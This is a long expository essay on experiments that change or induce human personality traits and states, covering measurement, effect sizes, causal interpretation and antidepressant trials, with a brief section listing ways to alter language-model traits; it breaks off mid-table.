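# Experiments that change human personality or induce states, and what they teach about manipulating traits in language models

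## Traits, states and how psychologists measure and change them

Personality traits are relatively lasting tendencies to think, feel and behave in certain ways. Psychologists measure them mostly with questionnaires, and have tried to change them with psychotherapy, medication and coaching. In other experiments they have put people into a passing mood, or told them to behave like an extravert during a group discussion, and then looked at their answers and behaviour. In both kinds of study, it is hard to tell what a change in people's answers shows about the trait. If a group's answers to an anxiety questionnaire change after a researcher tries to make them less anxious, the trait may have weakened and changed the answers it had been producing. The participants may also just have been in a better mood that week, or have guessed what the researcher hoped to find. Psychologists also disagree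 about whether any single thing causes the answers.

### Traits and states

Someone with anxiety as a trait worries more than most people do, in most months and about most things. Anxiety can also be a temporary state, as when a calm person feels anxious before a driving test and the feeling ends when the test does. Proponents of whole trait theory, which joins the two ideas, define a state as having the same feelings, thoughts and behaviour as the matching trait but for a shorter time. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* gives the full definition.

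The *State-Trait Anxiety Inventory* is a questionnaire that measures anxiety as a state and as a trait in separate parts. The state part measures how strong a feeling is, by asking respondents to rate statements such as "I am jittery" according to how they feel "right now", from "not at all" to "very much". The trait part measures how often a feeling comes, by asking them to rate statements such as "I worry too much over something that really does not matter" according to how they "generally" feel, from "almost never" to "almost always".

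Researchers usually measure a trait once per study, with a single global self-description. To follow states, they use experience sampling, which means questioning the same people repeatedly in daily life. *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis* compares the two approaches. Some studies also use measures that fall between them. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) had participants rate each week whether they had been "stressed" or "relaxed" during the past seven days, and kept this separate from the trait statement "I am someone who is relaxed and handles stress well". The separation matters because states vary so much. According to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, stable differences between people account for only 18 to 33 percent of the variance in momentary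 personality states, and most of the rest is variation within the same person from moment to moment.

People who fill in a trait questionnaire summarise many months on a single day. Someone who does so during a depressed spell may remember those months as gloomier than they were. Their trait score then improves when the spell lifts, even if their lasting tendency has not changed. Researchers call this a state artifact, and it is a concern in any trial that enrols people while they are ill.

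### The Big Five and the questionnaires behind them

Most experiments on changing personality use the Big Five, a set of broad traits. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers compassion, respect and trust. Conscientiousness covers orderliness, hard work and reliability. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel negative emotions, and some researchers score its opposite, emotional stability. Openness covers intellectual curiosity, imagination and appreciation of art.

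An inventory is a questionnaire whose answers add up to trait scores. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017), for example, presents one with 60 short statements, or items, that each complete the phrase "I am someone who...". Respondents rate each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each of the five broad traits, which psychologists call domains, has twelve items, four for each of its three narrower traits, or facets. The neuroticism domain, which Soto and John prefer to call negative emotionality, has the facets anxiety, depression and emotional volatility.

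The four anxiety items are "Worries a lot", "Can be tense", "Is relaxed, handles stress well" and "Rarely feels anxious or afraid". Agreeing with the last two indicates low anxiety, so their scores are reversed, with a 1 counting as 5, a 2 as 4, and so on. A person who answers 4, 4, 2 and 1 therefore scores 4, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4.25. Half the items on every scale are reversed to offset acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement. On a balanced scale, agreeing with "Worries a lot" cancels agreeing with "Rarely feels anxious or afraid".

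Facets of the same domain are loosely correlated. Soto and John found correlations between anxiety and depression of .64 in an internet sample and .56 among students, so plenty of people may worry a great deal without often feeling sad. They also cite Saucier and Goldberg's remark that a Big Five domain is "not so much one thing as a collection of many things". If that is right, a treatment could change part of a domain without changing the rest, and the domain score alone would not show this.

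All of this is self-report, in which people describe themselves. In an observer report, someone who knows the person fills in the same inventory about them. Soto and John collected observer reports for 184 students, mostly from friends and romantic partners. Self-descriptions and peer descriptions correlated at .56 on average across the five domains. Among facets, the correlation was .73 for sociability but only .27 for creative imagination, presumably because a friend can see how often someone goes out but not much of what they imagine.

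Observer reports are particularly useful in studies that try to change a trait. Participants in these studies often want to improve, and they may pick up on demand characteristics, the cues that reveal what the experimenter expects. Küchler and colleagues note that these influences tend to affect self-reports more than indirect measures like the Implicit Association Test, which infers a person's view of themselves from how fast they sort words into categories. A friend has less at stake than the participant, but a friend who knows about the therapy may also be looking for improvement, so an observer report is only a partial safeguard.

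### Why a change needs a comparison

People tend to sign up for therapy when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better two months later without it. Part of this improvement is recovery, and part is regression to the mean, which makes an unusually bad score likely to be followed by a less extreme one even without treatment. A before-and-after difference in one group is therefore weak evidence about the treatment's effect. A randomized trial addresses this problem by assigning people to a treatment group or a control group by chance. The two groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later gap too large to be luck must come from how the researchers dealt with them afterwards, and its meaning depends on what the control group received.

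The cheapest control is a waitlist, where the control group answers the same questionnaires on the same dates and gets the treatment later. In *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a review written partly by people from a company that develops such treatments, Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022) point out that a waitlist controls for natural recovery, regression to the mean and the effect of answering questions repeatedly. It does not control for expectations, because people on a waitlist know they are not being treated yet, while the treated group expects to get better. The comparison may therefore make the treatment look stronger than it is. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* cites Cristea's verdict that the waitlist is an "inadequate benchmark". The comparison also ends once the waiting group starts treatment.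 Küchler and colleagues surveyed participants again three and twelve months after an eight-week programme, but their waitlist comparison covers only the change from before the programme to its end.

A placebo group controls for the effect of expecting to get better. In a drug trial, its members take an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient, and if nobody can tell which pill they have, both groups have the same expectation of improving. Lutz and colleagues explain that this is much harder to arrange for psychotherapy because much of what helps seems to be common to all its forms, such as a supportive therapist, a structure for the week and the expectation of getting better. A sham therapy that keeps these features is not inert, but without them participants are likely to recognize it as a sham and work out which group they are in. Some researchers settle for an attention control,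 in which the control group gets about as much contact as the treated group.

With an active control, the comparison group gets another treatment that is already known to work. This is the fairest design for patients, but it tests whether the new treatment is better than the old one, or at least no worse. Showing that two treatments work equally well takes larger samples, and the conclusion depends on earlier placebo-controlled trials of the older treatment.

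### How big is a change?

A difference in questionnaire points means little to someone who doesn't know the questionnaire, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average. The result is an effect size, d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two group averages. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual way of pooling the standard deviations of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members:

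SD = √{[(n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

In an invented trial, a treated group and a waitlist group both start with an average neuroticism score of 3.10 on a five-point scale. At the end, the waitlist group averages 3.06 and the treated group 2.80, a difference of 0.26 points. If the standard deviation is 0.7 in both groups, d is 0.26 / 0.7, or about 0.37. A standard deviation of 0.7 is realistic because those of the domain scores in Soto and John's two samples ranged from 0.62 to 0.87.

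A person's neuroticism score falls by roughly 0.26 points when they answer one step lower on three of the twelve items and the same as before on the other nine. Because the domain score is the average of three facets, the group result could also come from a fall of 0.78 points in anxiety alone, with depression and volatility unchanged. Lakens describes another way to read d, as the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, which is 50 percent when there is no effect. Here, assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random person from the waitlist has about a 60 percent chance of scoring higher on neuroticism than a random treated person, so the groups overlap a great deal.

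By a common convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and notes that a reliable reduction in suicides with a d of only 0.1 would matter enormously. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* instead bases its benchmarks on the effects reported in a field, and for social psychology it lists 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 as small, medium and large. The invented trial's d of 0.37 is below medium on Cohen's scale but about typical for social psychology.

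Effect sizes from studies with and without a control group are comparable only if both use the same divisor. When researchers measure a single group twice, some divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2r·SD₁·SD₂), where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the two measurements and r is the correlation between them. Scores on Soto and John's domain scales correlated about .80 with scores on the same scales eight weeks later. With that correlation and the same standard deviation of 0.7 for both measurements, the divisor is 0.44, and the same 0.26-point change becomes an effect size of 0.59.

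### Changes meant to last and changes meant to pass

The experiments fall into two families. In the first, the researcher wants a change that lasts after the treatment stops. The treatment may be psychotherapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients practise questioning their gloomy predictions and facing situations they avoid. It may also be a drug, such as an antidepressant taken for weeks or months, or a coaching programme, in which healthy people choose a trait they would like to change and get regular exercises. These studies measure traits before and after the treatment, and the better ones measure them again months later. *The process and mechanisms of personality change* (Jackson and Wright, 2024) describes personality as fairly stable yet malleable, with changes that are often modest.

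The second family consists of inductions, which usually take one session and should wear off by the end of it or soon after. To induce a sad mood, researchers play a film clip or slow music, or ask people to recall something painful. In studies of instructed behaviour, they tell participants to be talkative and bold during a conversation, regardless of how they usually behave. In priming experiments, participants encounter words or pictures related to an idea, often in a task that seems to have another purpose, and researchers test whether this affects what they do next. A careful study includes a manipulation check, a separate measure of whether the induction had its intended effect, such as a rating of sadness straight after the film.

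Inductions give the experimenter much tighter control, since the same person can go through a sad and a neutral condition a week apart. But they provide only indirect evidence about traits. If ten minutes of sad music changes how people answer a question about how they *generally* feel, that suggests the questionnaire is sensitive to current mood, which makes the state artifact a more serious possibility in therapy trials. The line between inductions and interventions is also blurry. Acting outgoing for one afternoon is an induction, but doing it every day for ten weeks looks like an intervention. According to the theories of personality development that Küchler and colleagues draw on, lasting change happens gradually, through many changed states and the person's reflection on them.

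### Four ways to alter a language model

Researchers now run versions of both kinds of experiment on language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's response depends on its input, which is the conversation so far, and on its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers can change the input with a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as someone with given traits, such as a very anxious person. They can also add emotional text, such as a first-person account of a car accident, before presenting a questionnaire. The effects of both methods end with the conversation unless someone, or the surrounding software, copies the text into the next one. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes the weights, so its effects last across conversations. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead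 adds a chosen direction, a long list of numbers, to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while it runs. Steering lasts as long as the researcher keeps adding the direction, which may be for a single sentence or for every conversation over a month.

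## What changing a trait could show about its causal role

A coaching programme that raises people's scores on a twelve-statement extraversion questionnaire may do so by changing a single trait, extraversion, that influences all twelve answers. Researchers dispute whether such a trait exists. The dispute matters for experiments because the rival accounts can fit the same answers before the programme and still predict different changes afterwards.

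### Cause, network or summary

When psychologists fit a statistical model to a personality inventory, they usually treat the trait as a common cause, a single variable that produces the answers to all the items of a scale. They call this variable latent because nobody can observe it directly, and they infer it from the correlations among the answers. People who like parties also tend to have many friends, and on this account extraversion causes both. Among equally extraverted people, then, those who like parties should have no more friends than those who don't.

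Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that anyone who uses a latent variable model has to assume that the trait exists independently of the questionnaire. Researchers accept that their estimate of a person's extraversion may be wrong, which makes sense only if it has a true value. A trait also can't cause the answers if researchers construct it from them. *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by the same three researchers, builds on this idea by defining a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Whether an extraversion scale is valid then becomes partly an experimental question. If a researcher could really change someone's extraversion and the answers stayed the same, the scale would not be measuring it.

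*Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium* (Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, 2012) challenges the common-cause picture and describes personality as a system of connected components. Someone who likes people accepts invitations, enjoys some of the parties and makes friends there, who then invite them to more parties. Questionnaire answers about these things correlate because the things influence one another, and "extraversion" is a name for the cluster. On this view, an experimenter who wants to raise extraversion has to change something in the cluster, perhaps by getting people to go to more parties, because there is no separate variable behind it to raise.

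A trait may also be a summary of states. The psychologist William Fleeson used experience sampling over a couple of weeks and found that the average of each person's states was very stable from one week to the next, even though the individual states varied. He proposed treating the trait as the whole distribution of a person's states, which he called a density distribution. An average of states does not cause the states, just as a town's average rainfall does not make it rain. Whole trait theory, which he later developed with Eranda Jayawickreme, therefore adds an explanatory part, made up of the goals, beliefs and interpretations that lead a person to act extraverted on one occasion and not on another. These are causes, but there are many, and they need not all change together.

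Questionnaire data alone often can't distinguish between such accounts. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two models, one with a single latent variable and one with two, that predict exactly the same correlations among the observed variables. Fit alone gives no reason to prefer either model. An intervention can help because models that predict the same correlations may predict different results when somebody changes one of the variables.

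### Four ways to raise a score by the same amount

An invented extraversion scale has four items with standardized loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A standardized loading is the number of standard deviations by which the average answer to an item rises when the trait rises by one standard deviation. If the trait is the common cause of the answers and a programme raises it by 0.5 standard deviations, the items should rise by half their loadings, or 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, for a total of 1.15.

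A programme that only makes people like other people more, and raises that one answer by 1.15, produces the same total. The loadings imply that the total has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so each programme has an effect size of 0.41. A researcher who looks only at total scores can't tell the two programmes apart.

A network behaves differently again. The loadings imply a correlation for each of the six pairs of items, such as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the first two items and 0.15 for the last two. A network can reproduce all six correlations exactly. In one such network, each item affects only the items below it on the list. Raising liking people by one standard deviation then raises liking parties by 0.56, having friends by 0.40 and speaking up by 0.24, including indirect effects. Raising liking parties by one standard deviation raises having friends by 0.18 and speaking up by 0.11, and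 doesn't change liking people. The table gives the shifts, in standard deviations, when the total again rises by 1.15.

| Item (loading) | Common cause raised by 0.5 | Only "I like people" raised | Network, push on "I like people" | Network, push on "I like to go to parties" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like people (0.8) | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.52 | 0 |
| I like to go to parties (0.7) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
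| I have many friends (0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| I speak up in groups (0.3) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

On the common-cause account, the proportions in the first column should be the same whether therapy, a drug or a new job raised the trait. In the network, the pattern depends on which items the intervention affects directly. Researchers can test statistically whether items changed in proportion to their loadings, and a later section covers the results from real trials.

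The effects in the table can also be hard to tell apart in practice. In a trial with 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference on a single item is about 0.14. A push on parties would probably stand out, because the first item would stay at 0 instead of rising by 0.40. A push on liking people would not, because 0.52 is so close to 0.40. Detecting that gap reliably by comparing only final scores would take roughly a thousand people in each group.

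Some networks produce changes even more like those from a common cause. If two items each pass on 0.9 of any change to the other, a push on one feeds back between them until the two have risen in a ratio of 10 to 9. So proportional change is good evidence against a sparse network but weak evidence against a dense one with feedback. Timing could help, because network effects need time to spread. An experimenter who measured every few days might see changes in friends lag behind changes in parties, whereas a common cause should move both at once, unless one is slower to respond.

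On the summary account, no pattern of item change is wrong in itself. If the answers accurately reflect how people have been behaving, all four columns show a rise in the trait and differ only in which states went up. But the account does require a matching change in daily life. Someone who behaves two points more extravertedly on a seven-point scale for one of fourteen waking hours a day raises their average by 0.14. If their questionnaire score rises by much more than that, their self-description has changed more than their behavior. Researchers can check for this by combining the inventory with experience sampling, although the repeated ratings are also self-reports.

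### What counts as intervening on a trait

Every column of the table assumes that the researcher knows where the push landed. The philosopher James Woodward set out what that would take as part of interventionism, the view that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, applies this view to psychology, and gives the definition with a proviso: the other variables that are not on the path from X to Y must stay fixed while X changes. If X is extraversion, Y is the answer to "I have many friends" and the intervention is a coaching programme, Woodward's conditions are these:

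- The programme changes extraversion.
- The programme works like a switch that cuts extraversion off from its usual causes, so that for as long as the intervention lasts, a person's extraversion depends on the programme alone.
- The programme affects the answer only by way of extraversion.
- The programme is statistically independent of anything else that affects the answer by a route that bypasses extraversion.

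Random assignment ensures independence, but it doesn't ensure that the programme works only through extraversion, which depends on what happens in the sessions. A coach who persuades a participant to join a choir gives them friends directly, whether or not their extraversion changes. The participant has also spent weeks talking about being outgoing, and may interpret questionnaire items such as "I speak up in groups" with those conversations in mind.

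Eronen calls interventions fat-handed when they change several variables at once, and thinks psychological interventions typically do. He also calls them soft, meaning they don't completely determine the variable they target. Coaching nudges extraversion, for example, but temperament, mood and family still influence it. The effects of the trait itself don't make an intervention fat-handed. If coaching makes someone more extraverted and they make friends as a result, the new friends are among the effects the experiment is meant to detect.

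Suppose the items in the four-item example do have a common cause, and a fat-handed programme raises it by only 0.25 but also drills people in speaking up, which adds 0.575 directly to that item. The items then rise by 0.20, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.65, and the total again rises by 1.15. These rises are far from proportional to the loadings, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the scale has no common cause. Any test of how the items changed therefore also tests whether the programme acted only through the common cause.

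The obvious remedy is to check what the intervention changed, but Eronen doubts that psychologists can estimate this reliably, because of problems with psychological measurement. Traits are particularly difficult because, as Borsboom and colleagues also note, researchers usually can't identify a latent variable separately from its indicators. To check that a programme raised extraversion, researchers tend to use the same items that extraversion is supposed to explain. Observer reports or behaviour would be better checks, though the programme's side effects may change them too.

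Such checks have a poor record elsewhere in psychology. *Making inferential leaps* (2022), an article on manipulation checks, cites a review by Chester and Lasko (2020), which found that for most manipulations, researchers had either done no validation or shown only that the manipulation changed measures of its intended target. They had not tested whether it also changed things that should have stayed the same. A 2022 review of experiments that try to make climate change feel closer or more distant reports that the manipulation checks often failed.

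Insomnia treatment shows why this matters to the network account. *Psychopathological networks* (2022), which cites Eronen's paper, notes that cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia often combines restricting time in bed with attempts to change how patients think about sleep. If all the symptoms improve soon afterwards, the therapy may have relieved one symptom and the benefit then spread through the network, or it may have acted on several directly. Treatments that each act directly on only one symptom would settle the matter, but it is unclear whether anyone can make them.

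### How much the objection costs

Eronen's objection doesn't apply to the question most trials set out to answer, which is whether the programme raises scores. A researcher can assign people to a programme at random, so the programme can satisfy Woodward's conditions even if extraversion can't. Eronen draws a related distinction between relationships in which only the effect is psychological and those in which the cause is too, and considers the second kind deeply problematic. A trial can therefore show that coaching changes people without showing that a change in their extraversion caused the other changes.

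Softness also seems a smaller problem than fat-handedness. Economists often draw causal conclusions from soft interventions by using instrumental variables, which are outside influences that nudge a cause without fixing it. The nudge must be unrelated to other causes of the effect, and it must influence the effect only through the cause being studied. Random assignment ensures the first condition but not the second, which a fat-handed intervention can violate.

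Researchers can deal with side effects in two ways. They can add comparison groups that receive little beyond the suspected source of a side effect, such as an attention control that gets the weekly conversations without the exercises. Or they can combine interventions whose side effects differ, such as a drug that alters serotonin and coaching that teaches people to speak up in groups. If both changed the items in the same proportions, a shared cause would explain this much better than a coincidental match between unrelated side effects. This argument is weaker when the side effects are similar. Participants in therapy and in coaching all know that they are supposed to improve, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement with a placebo-controlled drug trial.

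If the trait is a summary of a person's states, part of the objection no longer applies. An intervention can't raise someone's average extraversion without raising some of their extraverted states, because the average consists of those states. A change in both at once therefore isn't evidence of a side route. Researchers would still need to find out which goals, beliefs or habits produce the states, and an intervention on any of those can be as fat-handed as one on a trait. Eronen suggests that psychologists put more effort into finding robust patterns without claiming that they are causal.

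### Differences between people and changes within one person

Loadings come from comparing many people at one time, but an intervention changes a person over time. Two variables can be related differently across people than within one person, and the relationship can even reverse. The methodologist Ellen Hamaker gives the example of typing, where people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly because they have had more practice, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual will make more mistakes.

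Borsboom and colleagues show how little researchers can infer about individuals from a standard measurement model. Suppose that 70 percent of people at John's level of intelligence answer a certain question correctly. Either every one of them, including John, might get it right on 70 percent of occasions, or 70 percent of them might always get it right and the rest never. The test data would be the same in both cases. To apply the model to individuals, researchers have to assume that it has the same form within each person as between people, which nothing else in the model implies. They can't test this assumption directly, because they would have to ask John the same question again and again, wiping his memory of it each time.

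The assumption can be badly wrong without a normal questionnaire study revealing it. Borsboom and colleagues report simulations in which Peter Molenaar and his co-workers created artificial people who each followed their own model, so that one factor might govern one person's answers over time and two factors another's. When the researchers compared everyone at a single time point, as a normal questionnaire study does, a model with one or two factors fitted excellently, even when most of the simulated people had a different structure. Molenaar's 2004 manifesto for the study of single persons gives the general condition, which he took from a branch of mathematics called ergodic theory. The structure of differences between people matches the structure of changes within a person only if the same model holds for everyone and its statistical properties stay constant over time. People who are developing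 or undergoing therapy violate the second requirement by definition. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a 1998 study of real data by Borkenau and Ostendorf, which found substantial discrepancies between the five-factor structure across people and the structure of individuals' variation over time.

Another, more philosophical objection is that a standard model gives each person one fixed position on the trait, and a constant can't explain variation within that person. Borsboom and colleagues contrast this with height. The sentence "If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached the upper shelves" makes sense because platform shoes would make him taller and would change his reach as much as replacing him with a taller man would. Nobody has shown this equivalence for intelligence or extraversion.

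Naftali Weinberger replied that a variable which causes anything in a population must cause it in at least some of the individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answers that a position on a latent variable is only a place in a ranking. A person can fall from one standard deviation above the mean to the mean because he got worse or because everyone else got better, and the model does not distinguish the two. Borsboom thinks this shows that a purely between-person reading is consistent, but he does not recommend it. He writes that studies of "the effect of antidepressants on depression" hardly make sense as claims about individual differences alone. Similarly, a researcher who tries to change someone's neuroticism needs it to be something that can change in that person.

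An experiment addresses this objection more directly than any further questionnaire study can, because the researcher supplies the change that the standard model lacks. But a randomized trial still gives only an average. If coaching people to be sociable raises assertiveness by 0.6 in half of them and does nothing for the rest, the average rise is 0.3, even though nobody's assertiveness rose by that amount. A 2018 preprint of Eronen's paper makes a similar point about confounders, which researchers can realistically hold fixed only at the group level.

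In a within-person experiment, the same people go through both conditions, ideally many times and in random order, so each person serves as their own comparison. With enough repetitions, researchers can estimate the effect on one person and see which of that person's answers change together. This only works if the effect wears off between sessions. Ten weeks of coaching can't be undone and repeated, so these experiments suit states, as when researchers tell people to act extraverted in some conversations and not in others. Generalizing from one person to many also looks safest for states. Borsboom and colleagues name mood, arousal and anxiety as candidates for dimensions on which one person varies over time in the same way that people differ from each other. They expect no such match for stable traits like the Big Five, which they think may explain differences between people while playing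 no causal role within any one person.

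## Trials of therapy and drugs that measured personality

Most researchers who have changed people's trait scores were trying to treat an illness. Clinical trials often include a personality questionnaire alongside the symptom scales, so psychologists can use the trials to study whether treatment changes a trait, how quickly and for how long. The patients' depression or anxiety usually improves at the same time, which makes changes in trait scores hard to interpret.

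### Two hundred studies pooled

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) pooled 207 studies that had measured traits repeatedly around a treatment. The studies date from 1959 to 2013 and had over 20,000 participants in total (Jarrett, 2017, *A little discussed effect of therapy*). Trait scores changed by an average d of 0.37 over an average of 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. Roberts, who led the review, writes in an account for clinical psychologists that the other Big Five traits changed slightly, except openness, which did not change. Patients with anxiety disorders changed most, and patients in treatment for substance use changed least.

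A d of 0.37 matches the effect in the invented trial in the first section, where it meant answering one step lower on three of twelve neuroticism items. Jarrett compares the gain in emotional stability to about half of what a person typically gains over a lifetime.

The average combines randomized experiments with studies that followed a single treated group. Roberts and colleagues found changes in both, and in the experiments the treated groups changed more than the controls, so natural recovery can't explain all of the change. It can still explain much of the change in any one treated group. For example, patients become much less neurotic after the unified protocol, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy meant to reduce neuroticism. *Does the unified protocol really change personality more than other interventions?*, a 2023 commentary, pools two randomized trials that compared the protocol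 with other cognitive behavioural therapies. The protocol's advantage was a d of 0.14, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.30. Most of the drop in neuroticism would apparently have happened with ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy, and some of it perhaps with no therapy.

Outside trials, however, people who had been in therapy tended to change for the worse, according to *Therapy experience in naturalistic observational studies is associated with negative changes* (Chow, Wagner, Roberts and colleagues, 2017). Therapy may not be the cause, since people often seek it when their lives are already getting worse.

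The type of therapy made little difference in the 2017 review. Roberts calls this the Dodo Bird Verdict, the traditional name for the finding that all therapies work about equally well, but he explains that the studies may have been too small to detect a difference. The average study had 91 participants. With 45 people in each of two therapies, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, and Roberts cites 0.2 as an optimistic estimate of how much therapies really differ. He says that detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 400 participants, which by the usual calculation is roughly the number needed in each group.

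The speed of the change surprised Roberts most. Most of it came in the first month of therapy, and it levelled off after about three. He writes that no existing conception of traits would predict this. But we would expect rapid change if the questionnaires partly measured mood, because a depressed mood can lift in weeks. The plateau is hard to interpret because nobody randomly assigned patients to short or long treatment. If those who improve quickly stop early and those who struggle carry on, the extra months will look useless even if they help.

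### Changed trait or lifted depression?

The better trait scores could be a state artifact. The rival explanation, which clinicians call cause correction, is that treatment changes a trait that made the person prone to depression, and the depression improves partly for that reason. Roberts says the best test would be to track states and traits together and see whether the change in one accounts for the change in the other. Too few of the 207 studies did this, so he and his colleagues relied on three indirect arguments, none of which he considers definitive.

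In the experiments, treated groups changed more than control groups. This is good evidence that treatment did something, but we would expect it whether treatment changed personality itself or only mood. A therapy that relieves depression better than a waitlist does will also remove more of any effect depression had on people's answers to the trait questions.

Another argument relies on a few studies of people who were not patients. Roberts writes that because the control groups were not in distress, there were "no placebo or regression to the mean effects", so the treated groups' gains are hard to attribute to passing states. He is mostly right about regression to the mean, because people who did not sign up at their worst have no unusually bad score to recover from. They also have no depression to lift.

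The claim about placebo effects doesn't follow. The people who expected to improve were in the treated group, so it doesn't matter whether the control group was in distress. Only a control group with equal expectations would have ruled out placebo effects, and some trials of coaching for healthy volunteers have since included one. The same confusion appears in *What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025), which used a waitlist group "to account for expectancy and demand effects", though a waitlist can do that only in part. The non-clinical studies in the 2017 review were also few and mostly short.

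The remaining argument is that the changes lasted. Roberts and colleagues found no sign of fading in follow-ups well over a year after therapy. A 2024 review, *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)*, also reports that neuroticism fell in all six studies that measured it, and in one was still lower 15 months after treatment. But lasting change doesn't rule out a state artifact, because someone whose depression stays away for two years would keep giving less gloomy answers throughout. The people who still answer questionnaires after a year may also be the ones who are doing well.

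Jarrett argues that if clients had only wanted to present themselves better, all their scores should have improved, and not every trait did. This counts against a general wish to look good but not against the state artifact, because the domain that changed most, neuroticism, is also the one closest to depression. Depression is one of the three neuroticism facets in Soto and John's inventory.

### The paroxetine trial

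*Personality change during depression treatment* (Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial that randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to paroxetine (120 people), placebo pills (60) or cognitive therapy (60). Paroxetine is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), an antidepressant that makes more of the neurotransmitter serotonin available in the brain. Clinicians who were not treating the patients rated the patients' depression on the interview-based Hamilton scale. The patients rated their own neuroticism and extraversion on a questionnaire with twelve items per trait.

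After eight weeks, the placebo patients' depression had improved by 1.2 standard deviations. Their neuroticism had fallen by only 0.18, which was not statistically significant, and their extraversion had hardly changed. Paroxetine patients changed more on both traits. Schalet, Tang and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the same trial in *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*. They report that the placebo group had 75 percent of the paroxetine group's improvement in depression but only 23 percent of its reduction in neuroticism, which implies that neuroticism fell by about 0.8 standard deviations on paroxetine.

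The placebo group is a problem for the state-artifact view. If depressed mood inflates neuroticism scores, the group's large improvement in depression should have reduced them noticeably. Some of that improvement may have been regression to the mean, because patients had to score at least 20 on the Hamilton scale to join, while neuroticism had no threshold. But regression can't explain all of it, because scores on the psychological items of a separate self-report anxiety scale, which also had no threshold, fell by about half a standard deviation in the placebo group.

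Tang and colleagues then compared patients whose depression had improved equally. The Carlat Report's *Can SSRIs Change Personality?* explains that they paired each placebo patient with a paroxetine patient who had improved by the same amount. The paroxetine patients reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. (The Carlat Report gives these two figures the wrong way round.)

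The ratios are less precise than they look because the placebo group's change was close to zero. The reported P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.38 standard deviations for the placebo group's fall in neuroticism. In the full groups, before matching, neuroticism fell by 0.8 standard deviations on paroxetine, about four times the placebo group's 0.18 but only about twice the interval's upper limit. The difference between the groups is better evidence than any ratio.

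### What matching can prove

Random assignment makes the full paroxetine and placebo groups comparable, but not the matched pairs, because Tang and colleagues matched patients on improvement, an outcome the treatment had already affected. Suppose two patients each improved by 10 points and the drug itself adds 3. Natural recovery, attention and hope account for all 10 of the placebo patient's points but only 7 of the paroxetine patient's. Matching therefore pairs placebo patients with paroxetine patients who would have improved less on placebo.

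This could bias the comparison in either direction. If people who recover strongly by themselves also become less neurotic, neuroticism would fall more among the placebo patients, and the comparison would understate the drug's effect on it. If they tend to be people who were never very neurotic and had little room to improve, the comparison would overstate the effect. Tang and colleagues couldn't rule out either bias from the matched pairs, because they had no measure of how much each patient would have recovered without treatment.

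Measurement error could also bias the comparison. Hamilton ratings are noisy, and the drug group improved more on average, so paroxetine patients would tend to have truly improved slightly more than placebo patients with the same measured improvement. The average improvement was about 1.6 standard deviations on the drug and 1.2 on placebo. If 30 percent of the variance in improvement were noise, matched paroxetine patients would really have improved by about 0.12 standard deviations more than their partners (30 percent of the 0.4 gap). That is far less than the neuroticism gap of about 0.6, so noise alone probably doesn't explain it.

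Patients with equal Hamilton totals can also have improved on different symptoms. Schalet and colleagues point out that 11 of the 17 Hamilton items concern bodily symptoms, such as insomnia and loss of appetite, which neuroticism questionnaires leave out. When they analysed psychological and bodily symptoms separately, paroxetine clearly beat placebo on the psychological ones (d = 0.74 on the Hamilton scale) but not on the bodily ones (d = 0.23, not significant). A paroxetine patient and a placebo patient with the same total may therefore differ in mood and guilt, the symptoms most likely to affect answers about neuroticism.

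Schalet and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 86 paroxetine and 45 placebo patients with complete symptom data, this time controlling for psychological symptoms alone. They also tested whether the drug still improved symptoms after they controlled for neuroticism.

| Advantage of paroxetine over placebo on | Controlling for | d | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Psychological items, Hamilton depression scale | 0.50 | .02 |
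| Neuroticism | Psychological items, Hamilton anxiety scale | 0.68 | <.001 |
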